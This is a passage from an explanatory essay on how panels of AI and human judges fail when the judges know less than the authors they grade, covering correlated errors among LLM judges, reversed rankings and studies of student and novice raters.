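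Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that even two tests can be enough, if researchers use them in two populations with different rates of disease. Each test has two error rates and each population has one disease rate, which makes six unknowns, and the results supply six independent proportions. This assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. For judges, the equivalent would be two groups of authors, one stronger than the other, and each judge would have to assess both groups equally well. That is doubtful if the judges know less than the stronger group.

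### What dependent errors do to these estimates

The equations also require each judge's errors to be independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. Suppose instead that a quarter of the proofs are deceptive, so bad ones look good and good ones look bad. On these proofs, each judge follows the appearance as reliably as they follow the truth elsewhere. Judge 1 is then right on 90% of the ordinary proofs and 10% of the deceptive ones, or 70% overall.

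| Judge | Standard solution | Mirror solution | A quarter of proofs deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 60% |

Each of the three columns produces the same agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%. Every judge in the last column is better than chance, so the usual assumption that judges do better than chance doesn't exclude it. The method recovers how accurately the judges detect apparent quality, which is the pass-or-fail version of q + b, and adding more judges won't help if the same appearances deceive them.

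*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and concludes that the estimates have no basis when independence fails. With three tests, the data can't show whether independence fails, because all seven independent proportions are needed to estimate the seven unknowns (two error rates for each test and the disease rate).

An analyst with more judges can drop the independence assumption and model the dependence instead. Albert and Dodd (2004) examined medical models of this kind in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, they found that a test's estimated accuracy depends on which form of dependence the analyst assumes, and that analysts can almost never use the data to distinguish between the competing models. In later work, Albert and Dodd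 found that having definitive results for even a small percentage of the cases made the estimates much less sensitive to this choice.

A newer version for AI judges has the same limitation. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes models in which judges influence or resemble one another, and suggests first testing whether the judges' scores are still correlated after accounting for the estimated labels. This test can detect a small group of judges that make the same mistakes, such as three out of ten. It would find nothing in the deceptive-proof example, because the estimated labels would already contain the shared error.

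Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general result about the share of items that are truly positive, which they call θ. Each possible pattern of votes, such as pass-pass-fail, has a frequency P in the data, and

P = (1 − θ) × P₀ + θ × P₁

Let θ be the share of items that are good, and let P be the observed frequency of a given pattern of votes. Then P = θP₁ + (1 − θ)P₀, where P₁ is the pattern's frequency among good items and P₀ its frequency among bad ones. If errors can depend on one another in any way, the analyst can set both P₀ and P₁ equal to P. The equation then holds for every θ from 0 to 1, so the votes contain no information about how much of the work is good. Assuming that good items get at least as many passes as bad ones does not help, because the two can still be equal.

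This is a worst case, since few people would use judges whose votes might be unrelated to the truth, but it shows that the missing information has to come from outside the votes. Chen and colleagues use outside evidence about accuracy to set limits on θ. For example, if a panel passes 60% of the work, and separate checks show that it passes at least 80% of good items and fails at least 70% of bad ones, then between 43% and 75% of the work is good. Methods that recover the truth when the majority is wrong also need something besides the votes, such as each judge's forecast of how the others will vote.

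### How often language models make the same mistakes

When researchers have an answer key, they can measure how far models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards, the first with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the second with 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This happened 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choices would match 13% of the time, and 60% of the time on the second, where random choices would match 33% of the time.

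Models from the same company chose the same wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. Kim and colleagues also simulated judging by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. An author who answered every question correctly would score no higher than the judge's own accuracy.

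Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge 39 others on 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. They measured how alike two models were with an index called CAPA, which compares how often the two agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

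All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could grade against an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

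In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and limited to multiple-choice tests.

### What a panel of AI judges is worth

Several studies in 2026 turned such correlations into a number of effective votes, which is how many judges with independent errors would give an equally precise average. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

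effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judges stays below 1/ρ, however large the panel. In the running example, b and e each have a variance of 0.5, so ρ is 0.5. Ten judges are then equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, and no panel is equivalent to more than 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 reasoning items, most of which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main set, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared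 with a predicted 0.02%.

Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time on the main set, slightly less often than a plain majority vote, and at best closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on these items, and suggests that the problem is specific to language models. But the comparison favours people because the answer key is the majority view of the same people, so an error that most of them make counts as the right answer.

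*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tried 32 models on the same kinds of items and still got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, got 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of models and prompts.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared weaker and stronger judges on 400 pairs of responses, where the judge has to pick the better one:

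| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |

The three models in the last row come from different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues show how this can mislead someone comparing two systems. They drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of the benchmark. A test that counted every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. On the mathematics questions, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

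The high correlation among the strongest judges may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that each judge independently misjudges 4% of the pairs and that 4% of the labels in the key are wrong. The judges will appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of about 0.46, although their actual errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random mislabelling barely changed their main estimate, but that estimate is for the ten weaker judges, whose own errors far outnumber any mistakes in the key. The same doubt applies to the finding that better models err more alike. As judges approach the accuracy of the key, researchers need a more accurate key to distinguish the judges' shared errors from the key's mistakes.

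### When diverse judges help

Using more varied judges helps to the extent that they have different blind spots. Suppose that half the variance of b in the running example is common to all judges, and the other half is common only to judges from the same family. Ten judges from ten families would then have a correlation of 0.87 with true quality, compared with 0.80 for ten from one family, and the ceiling would rise from 0.82 to 0.89. Reliability would fall slightly, from 0.97 to 0.94, because the varied judges agree less, so a tester who chose the panel with the higher agreement would choose the worse one.

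Models from different companies may still have the same blind spots. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in all-Qwen3 juries, so repeated votes of that kind add almost no information.

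Mixing strong and weak judges increased independence more in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Errors of frontier models and small open models correlated at 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority's accuracy rose much less, from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three-company panel reached 93.3% with far fewer effective votes. A weak judge's errors may be independent mainly because it makes so many. The number of effective votes reflects how much the judges' errors overlap but not how often each judge errs.

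Li and colleagues found a better tradeoff by starting with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replacing at most two members with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less. Diversity, by their measure, rose 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. However, they needed the answer key to choose the replacements.

Whether a panel beats its best member depends on how much better that member is than the others and how much the judges' errors overlap. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Kohli's panel beat its best judge by 0.2 points on one set but trailed it by 6.5 on another, where one model was much stronger than the rest. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that the best judge changes from task to task, and that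 a jury chosen for each item did better than both a fixed jury and the best single judge.

These comparisons favor the single judge in one respect, because finding out which judge is best requires trusted labels. Someone without them may reasonably prefer a varied panel to guard against picking a bad judge. But the panel protects only against errors on which its members differ, and even a different kind of model may not differ much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by Jev, a "decision model" that the paper contrasts with language models. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

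## When errors grow with the quality of the work

A shared error does more damage when its size depends on who wrote the work. A severe judge takes about the same amount off every score, and the tester can add it back. But a judge who knows less than the author may be fair to weak authors, harsh to strong ones and harshest to the best. A single offset per judge can't correct all of those scores, and they may even put the authors in reverse order.

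### A ranking in reverse

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 70 right, and marks two authors' answers by comparing them with the judge's own. Author A gets those 70 questions right and 10 more. Author B gets the same 70 right and 20 more.

The judge grades A and B on 100 yes-or-no questions and passes every answer that matches the judge's own. A and the judge are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 20. Their answers match on those 20 too, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. A therefore scores 90, although only 80 of A's answers are right. B has 90 right answers but scores 80.

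| Author | True score | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| A perfect author | 100 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

As an author improves, the judge has fewer mistakes to overlook and more right answers to reject, both of which lower the score.

The judge's scores for A and B average 85, which is also their true average, so even a comparison with a perfect judge would show no severity to correct. In the earlier notation, the shared error b is +10 for A, −10 for B and −30 for the perfect author. It falls by 2 points for each point q rises, so q + b falls by 1. If b fell by only 1 point for each point of q, all three authors would tie. If it fell more slowly than that, the ranking would be correct but the gaps between authors would be too small.

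This judge knows the answer to most of the questions, yet passes all 30 of the wrong answers by A and B and only 140 of their 170 right ones. So even a judge who is a fairly good author can pass strong authors' wrong answers more often than their right ones, contrary to the usual assumption.

### The general result

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens under two conditions. The questions have two possible answers, and every author is right wherever the judge is right. Then

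judge's score = judge's accuracy + (1 − author's accuracy)

The first term counts the questions that both get right. The second counts the author's mistakes, all of which the judge shares. The author's accuracy has a minus sign, so the judge ranks these authors in reverse order of accuracy.

The first condition matters less than it seems. Even if the questions have more options and two wrong answers coincide only a third of the time, A scores 76.7 and B 73.3, which is still the wrong order. The second condition matters more. When an author gets another question right, the score rises only if the judge knows the answer. A better author can therefore still score higher if enough of the improvement is on questions the judge knows. Dorner and colleagues support this condition with a finding by Mania and Sra (2020) that when one classifier beats another, it is mostly right on the same cases and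 some more. That finding allows for exceptions, so a complete reversal is an extreme case.

They illustrate both possibilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a constructed case, GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right, supplied the answer key for grading Claude Sonnet and fictitious improved versions of it, which the researchers made by correcting some of its wrong answers. This key ranked them in reverse order, so on the corrected questions GPT-4 must have given Claude's original wrong answer more often than the right one. In a real case, Llama 3 70B (79% right) judged the ten best models on the HELM leaderboard in July 2024, and its ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

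A judge's errors do much less harm when they are unrelated to the authors' errors. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge who gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, and the ranking on MMLU barely changed. In the yes-or-no example, a judge who was right 70% of the time and erred at random would give A about 62 and B about 66. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 4, but B would be ahead.

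### Why high agreement does not limit the bias

Researchers often defend an AI judge by reporting how often its verdicts agree with the truth or with experts. This rate doesn't measure bias, because it depends on the sum of the two kinds of wrong verdict, while bias depends on the difference between them. In the example, the judge is right 70% of the time for both A and B, but A gains 10 points and B loses 10.

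Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's agreement is r, its bias can be as large as 1 − r. The judge can overrate an author by that much if the author makes enough mistakes for it to overlook, or underrate an author by that much if the author gives enough right answers for it to reject. A judge with 90% agreement might overrate one author by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so only a true difference of more than 20 points guarantees the right order. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing the right order for a difference of about 2 points would require agreement above 99% for every author. The AI judges in MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, agreed with experts 85% of the time.

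A judge's errors can lower a strong author's score more than they can raise it. Suppose an author is right 98% of the time and the judge's verdicts are correct 90% of the time. In every 100 answers, the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts, but only 2 answers are wrong and could be overrated. The judge must therefore fail at least 8 right answers, and the author's net loss is at least 6 points.

A tester can estimate the judge's bias for each author from trusted labels. However, Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the author can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

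### The same judge with stronger authors

*Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems, came with Omni-Judge, a small model trained to decide whether an author's final answer matches a reference answer. Omni-Judge ranked the models tested at the time in the same order as GPT-4o did.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) used Omni-Judge to grade five newer models on 4,181 cleaned-up problems. Its ranking differed from that of GPT-5 mini, a stronger judge, which put Gemini 3 Pro first. For three of the five models, Omni-Judge's scores were about 3 points below GPT-5 mini's on the easiest quarter of the problems and 7 to 12 points below on the hardest. For the other two, they were about 2 points below on the easiest quarter and 2 to 4 points above on the hardest. A severity term can remove the average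 difference between the judges, but not a difference that changes direction from one model to another.

Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. After excluding flawed problems, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. Both judges had the reference answer, so Omni-Judge lacked the mathematics to recognise that answer in another form. The mathematicians did not check a sample of the cleaned-up problems on which the judges agreed, so the audit provides little evidence about errors that the two judges share.

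Retraining can help a judge assess stronger authors more accurately. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to pick the right answer from a pair by the same author. They divided the authors into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained nine judges on weak authors' answers, using three base models and three training methods. All nine were less accurate on strong authors' answers, and training on strong authors' answers instead raised that accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

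The strong authors' pairs may also have been harder, but this can't be the whole explanation, because with one exception, judges trained on strong authors' answers did worse on the weak authors' pairs. A judge's discrimination therefore depends partly on whose work it was trained on. Singh and colleagues could retrain their judges because they had an answer key for the strong authors' work.

### A rater model in which discrimination runs out

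The same failure is easy to build into the many-facet Rasch model. In the pass-or-fail version, with difficulty and severity set to zero, the log-odds of a pass equal the author's ability. If a judge has ability 1, and the judge's discrimination is 1 up to that level and zero above it, the judge sees every stronger author as having ability 1. A worse judge mistakes unfamiliar methods for errors, so discrimination above that level is negative, −0.5 in this example.

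| Author's ability | Ordinary Rasch judge passes | Judge with zero discrimination above 1 passes | Judge with negative discrimination above 1 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 50% |

If every judge in the pool has the same limit, the tester's Rasch model will estimate the four abilities in the third column as 0, 1, 1 and 1. In the last column, it will estimate them as 0, 1, 0.5 and 0, giving the best author the same estimate as the worst. The model fits these pass rates perfectly, so fit statistics will not reveal the problem.

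### Estimating the extra terms

An analyst could add a term for each combination of judge and author, or let each judge's discrimination drop at some point on the scale. Neither addition helps if all the judges have the same limit, because their scores don't differ in a way the new terms could explain. The analyst could equally well treat the perceived ability (0, 1, 1, 1) as the true ability and keep discrimination constant.

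Judges with different limits score an author differently when the author's ability is above the lower limit. Suppose one judge has a limit of 1 and another has a limit of 3, and they score two authors with abilities of 1 and 3. Both judges pass the weaker author 73% of the time, but the first passes the stronger author 73% of the time and the second 95%. An analyst can tell from the scores that the judges differ by 2 logits on the stronger author, but not whether the first judge is missing real quality, which would make the author's ability 3, or the second is responding to an impressive style, which would make it 1. Analysts commonly make the judge-by-author terms for each author add up to zero, which would put the ability at 2 and be wrong in both cases.

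If we assume that judges sometimes miss real differences but never see false ones, the second judge must be right. This assumption is plausible for a short calculation that a competent judge can check, but much less so for a persuasive essay. We could test it with trusted labels for work by a few strong authors.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, work out what AI judges' choices between pairs of authors can determine. Their model is

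log-odds that judge k prefers author i to author j = γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here s is an author's quality and γ is a judge's discrimination. They prove that enough comparisons determine both, apart from the zero point and the scale. Like Uto and Ueno, they must require discrimination to be positive to rule out the reverse ranking. They note that γ measures fit to the learned ranking, not correctness.

Weighting the judges this way raised the correlation with a human-based ranking of chatbots from 0.970 to 0.996. This supports the method where human preferences are an adequate standard, but none of the chatbots was stronger than GPT-4, and the test did not measure correctness separately.

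The model gives each judge one γ for all authors and assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Xu and colleagues suggest letting γ vary with features of the task, and try this with question length. Unlike question length, how far an author is ahead of a judge can't be measured without knowing the author's true quality. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an extension that lets a judge's error rates vary between different kinds of output. The accuracy of that kind of correction depends on the quality of the evidence about error rates on the strongest authors' work.

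### When the judges are also authors

Peer grading gives some information about each judge's own level, because every judge also submits work. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) used 63,199 grades from two runs of an online course on designing websites and other interfaces. The course scored each submission as the median of four other students' grades.

Their simplest model adds a bias for each grader to the true score. A second also estimates how reliable each grader is, and a third lets bias carry over from one assignment to the next. The fourth ties the grader's reliability to the grader's own grade:

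variance of a grader's errors = 1 / (β₀ + β₁ × grader's own true grade)

If β₁ is positive, the grades that better students give vary less around the true score, so the model gives them more weight. The model estimates students' own grades and their reliability as graders together, since each depends on the other.

To compare the methods, Piech and colleagues took a few submissions that about 160 students each had graded. They repeatedly drew four of those grades and measured how far each method's result was from the average of all the students' grades. The typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points, were:

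| Method | First course | Second course |
|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| Correct for bias | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| Also estimate each grader's reliability | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Also carry bias over between assignments | 5.40 | 4.75 |
| Correct for bias and tie reliability to the grader's own grade | 5.30 | 4.73 |

Correcting for bias alone produced about 95% of the improvement in the first course. Using the grader's own grade helped only slightly more, partly because each student graded few submissions. In simulated data, estimating reliability separately for each grader made a notable difference only when graders marked more than ten assignments.

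The comparison can't show whether the models correct an error that most students share, because Piech and colleagues used the average of the students' grades as the truth. They chose it over the staff's grades because they thought that differences between the two mostly came from ambiguities in the rubric. They do suggest using staff grades in training, so that the model learns to give more weight to students who grade as the instructors do.

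Their fourth model also leaves out the gap between grader and author. It assigns a student with a poor grade the same error variance on a weak submission as on a brilliant one. Suppose three graders have grades of 60, 70 and 80, and none can recognise anything above their own level. If a submission deserves 95, they score it 60, 70 and 80. The plain average is 70, and weighting the graders in proportion to their own grades raises it only to 71.

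Measured against the model's estimates, the real graders were least biased when they graded work of about their own standard. The weakest students graded the best submissions notably too high, and the best students graded the worst submissions too low. Graders overall also pulled scores towards the middle, which lowered the grades of good work. However, students graded the very best and very worst submissions most consistently, so errors do not always grow with quality. A good website may be easy to recognise even for someone who could not design it.

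Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models. As Xu and colleagues describe the scheme, the models judge one another, and a model that wins more comparisons gets more weight as a judge. This works if good authors win. But if four of five models share a misconception, they may vote against the one that doesn't, and the scheme will then give the best-informed judge the least weight.

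### When the scale changes its meaning

Even a competent judge cannot give better work a higher mark than the scale allows. *SimGuide* (2026) compared ways of giving an AI agent information about its user, and measured how well the agent's plans followed the user's preferences. The scores distinguished the methods in all five pairs when the agent was Llama 3.3 70B, in three when it was GPT-4o, and in only two when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, because so many of Claude's plans already had the top score. If an author gets the top mark on everything, the Rasch model cannot put an upper limit on the author's ability.

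*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling, and stagnated when they are indistinguishable but still below it. The judge in the earlier table who passes every strong author 73% of the time would produce stagnation. A tester might conclude that the authors had stopped improving when the judge was just unable to tell strong authors apart.

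A richer record can recover some of the lost information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses records of how models solved a task to predict their performance on harder tasks. Hiding the models' reasoning made the prediction errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science.

Better work can also get a lower mark when the answer key is rigid. Ballon and colleagues found 61 problems that originally came with a picture. In 28 cases GPT-5 correctly replied that it could not solve the problem without the missing picture. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A weaker author who guessed might have passed.

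On another problem, the reference answer listed four pairs of numbers, and GPT-5 gave a general formula that covers those and others, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 mini marked the formula wrong because it was told to treat the reference answer as correct. Omni-Judge passed it, but for the wrong reasons. Replacing Omni-Judge, the weaker judge, with GPT-5 mini would have made this score worse. Ballon and colleagues recommend allowing partial credit and abstentions, which would help with the missing pictures but not with an incomplete reference answer.

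The construct can also change without any change to the rubric. Suppose that judges can follow elementary proofs but score advanced ones for polish:

| Proof | Correct | Polished | Every judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, first | Yes | No | Pass |
| Elementary, second | No | Yes | Fail |
| Advanced, first | Yes | No | Fail |
| Advanced, second | No | Yes | Pass |

The judges agree on all four proofs, and a rater model puts the correct elementary proof at the same level as the false advanced one. The scores measure correctness among weak authors and polish among strong ones.

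*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even leading AI models judged very inconsistently, and suggests that they may apply different criteria to different answers to the same question. It tested whether judges improve if they first write a rubric for the question and then use it for every answer. A fixed rubric gives every answer the same stated criteria, but a judge who can't follow an advanced proof still can't judge whether it is correct.

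Checking the judges against trusted labels may also miss the change, because trusted labels are easiest to get for elementary proofs, and the judges in the table make no mistakes on those.

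## What happens when less expert people grade more expert ones

Students rate their professors, readers without literary training compare the work of trained writers, and testing bodies short of examiners hire people who have never taught. Researchers have checked some of these judgments against later outcomes or experts' scores, which gives some idea of whether the judges' errors are constant offsets, noise that averages out, or mistakes they share.

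### Students rating their teachers

Professors usually know far more about their subject than their students do, but nearly all North American universities ask students to rate the teaching, and many use the ratings in promotion decisions. If the ratings are meant to measure how much students learn from a professor, the students' later results can provide an outside measure.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, where the registrar assigns students to professors at random. Its main results concern introductory calculus. All the professors followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam, and they divided the marking by question, with one professor marking the first question for every student and another marking the second. Lenient professors could therefore do little to raise their own students' grades. Students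 then had to take more advanced courses that build on calculus, again with randomly assigned professors.

Carrell and West measured each calculus professor in two ways, by students' grades in calculus and by their grades in later courses. When they ranked the professors, student ratings correlated 0.36 with the calculus measure and −0.31 with the later-course measure. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

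Severity is an unlikely explanation, because random assignment gave no professor a systematically harsher group of students. Noise would pull the correlation towards zero, not below it. If the negative correlation is real, the students must share an error, such as preferring teaching that pays off in the next exam. Professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West similarly speculate that the less experienced ones taught closely to it while the more experienced ones covered the subject more broadly. Students of senior professors did worse in calculus than students of junior lecturers, but better afterwards.

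The reversal is less certain than these figures make it look. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by only about 0.05 standard deviations, so the estimates for individual professors are rough. The two measures had a rank correlation of −0.68, but the variances in the underlying model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which was not statistically significant. In an earlier draft, Carrell and West report the milder finding that ratings across all subjects predict later results poorly. The safer conclusion is that students noticed what helped them in the current course but not what would help them in the next.

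Most other studies compare sections of one course that have different instructors but the same final exam. If students can judge teaching, the sections with higher ratings should have higher exam scores. Peter Cohen's 1981 review found an average correlation of 0.43, which defenders of ratings cited for decades. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found 0.23 across 97 such comparisons.

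Uttl and colleagues argue that even this correlation is too high, because many of the comparisons were tiny. Two comparisons with five sections each had correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. With ten sections, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and journals prefer significant results, so the correlations in small published studies tend to be exaggerated. In the three largest comparisons, with 190, 119 and 85 sections, the correlations were 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09. The average was 0.16 in the 34 comparisons that allowed for students' prior ability. Correcting for the small-study problem reduced it to −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.07. They conclude that students do not learn more from professors with higher ratings.

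But even perfect judges would get a fairly low correlation in these studies. The average exam score of a class of 20 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If professors' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the Academy's calculus course, a perfect rating would correlate with one section's exam average at only

0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.22

Professors of the Academy's later courses differed more, with a standard deviation of 0.136, which would raise the ceiling to about 0.52. Against a ceiling of 0.22, an average of 0.16 would be a good result and −0.06 a bad one. How we judge ratings therefore depends heavily on whether we correct for small studies, and the results of the largest comparisons are a good reason to do so.

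Marsh (2007), in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching*, defends ratings by citing studies that relate them to many outcomes besides exam scores, including motivation, plans to continue with the subject, and the views of former students and trained observers. Some of these outcomes are also judgments by students, who may make the same errors. Benton and Li (2019), who also defend ratings in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, urge readers to ask how far a critical study generalises, which is a fair question about a study at a military academy with small classes and a fixed syllabus.

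Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, argue that students have watched the teaching firsthand many times, and recommend ratings as one source of evidence among several. Linse (2017) adds that misusing ratings does not make them useless. Both points are reasonable for things students can observe, such as whether a professor explains clearly or returns work on time. Uttl and colleagues also accept ratings as feedback for the professor and as a measure of satisfaction. Much of the disagreement is about what the ratings measure.

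### Novices rating creative work

Psychologists often measure creativity by asking a panel of experts to score work independently, without a rubric. Experts are expensive, so some researchers use students instead. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) tested this substitution in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, using 205 short science-fiction poems by college students. Ten published poets and 106 other college students rated the poems' creativity from 1 to 6, based on their own sense of what is creative.

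| | Published poets | College students |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.09 | 4.47 |
| Reliability of the whole panel | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Estimated reliability of ten judges | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Judged against the poets' ratings, the students made all three kinds of error. They were more lenient by about 1.4 points, which a severity correction would remove. This figure is doubtful, because the students' highest average for a poem was 6.88 on a scale that ended at 6. Individual students were also noisier, so ten students were much less reliable than ten poets. With 106 students, though, most of the noise averaged out, and their panel was more reliable than the poets' panel.

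The two panels' average ratings still correlated at only 0.22. Given their reliabilities, the correlation would have been about 0.88 if both panels had followed the same standard and differed only through noise. Removing the remaining noise would raise the actual figure only to about 0.24. Choosing a panel by reliability alone would have favored the students, who agreed with one another but mostly on something other than what the poets were rewarding.

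Kaufman and colleagues allow that the students' ratings may be meaningful, comparing them to popular film awards, which measure what audiences enjoy. They also concede that experts, too, can be biased or use the wrong standards. No outside measure of a poem's creativity exists to show which group judged better. The poems were not written by experts, so the study compares two kinds of judge but does not test what happens as the author improves.

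Partial expertise seems to help. Kaufman and colleagues recount an early study of 22 collages by children, in which artists' ratings correlated 0.65 with those of art teachers and 0.44 with those of psychologists. Gifted high school students who were keen on creative writing also agreed fairly well with experts. Kaufman and Baer (2012) review such studies in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and suggest "quasi-experts", people with some background in the field, as a compromise.

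Recent comparisons of human and AI writing come closer to the case of a judge who knows less than the author. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgments from 28 readers with master's-level training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers, who compared excerpts by trained writers with excerpts by language models imitating the same literary style. When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of about 8 to 1 on quality. The general readers chose the AI writing 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

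The general readers barely agreed about quality (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers). Their choices therefore look mostly like noise or personal taste, plus a slight shared preference for the AI text. Adding readers would average out the noise but leave the preference, so a small shared error can decide a large vote even when individual readers seem to agree on almost nothing. If each reader independently had a 58% chance of choosing the AI version of any pair, the majority of 101 readers would choose it about 95% of the time.

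A less expert grader's disagreement with trained readers is an error only if the trained readers are right. Their agreement may partly reflect the taste that writing programmes teach, which the human authors had also learned. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identifies a group of readers, mostly without literary training, who give weight to readability, varied vocabulary and sentence complexity. It also lists earlier studies in which ordinary readers preferred AI texts even to work by famous authors, while literary experts preferred professional writers to AI. A severity term cannot account for judges valuing different qualities in a text.

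The gap between expert and lay judgments can also close without anybody learning to judge better. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared expert and lay majority votes before and after the researchers trained the AI models further on an author's books. Before this training, the two groups differed by 38.7 percentage points in how often they preferred the human writing on quality. Afterwards, they differed by 6.7 points, and both preferred the AI text. Most of the change came from the experts, whose preference shifted towards AI by 44.9 points, compared with 12.9 for the lay readers.

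The study suggests that training removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts had used to recognise AI text. The AI writing may have become better than the human writers', or the experts may have relied on those habits as a sign of poor writing and had less to judge by without them. Neither the votes nor the new agreement between experts and lay readers shows which explanation is right.

### Exam markers without the usual background

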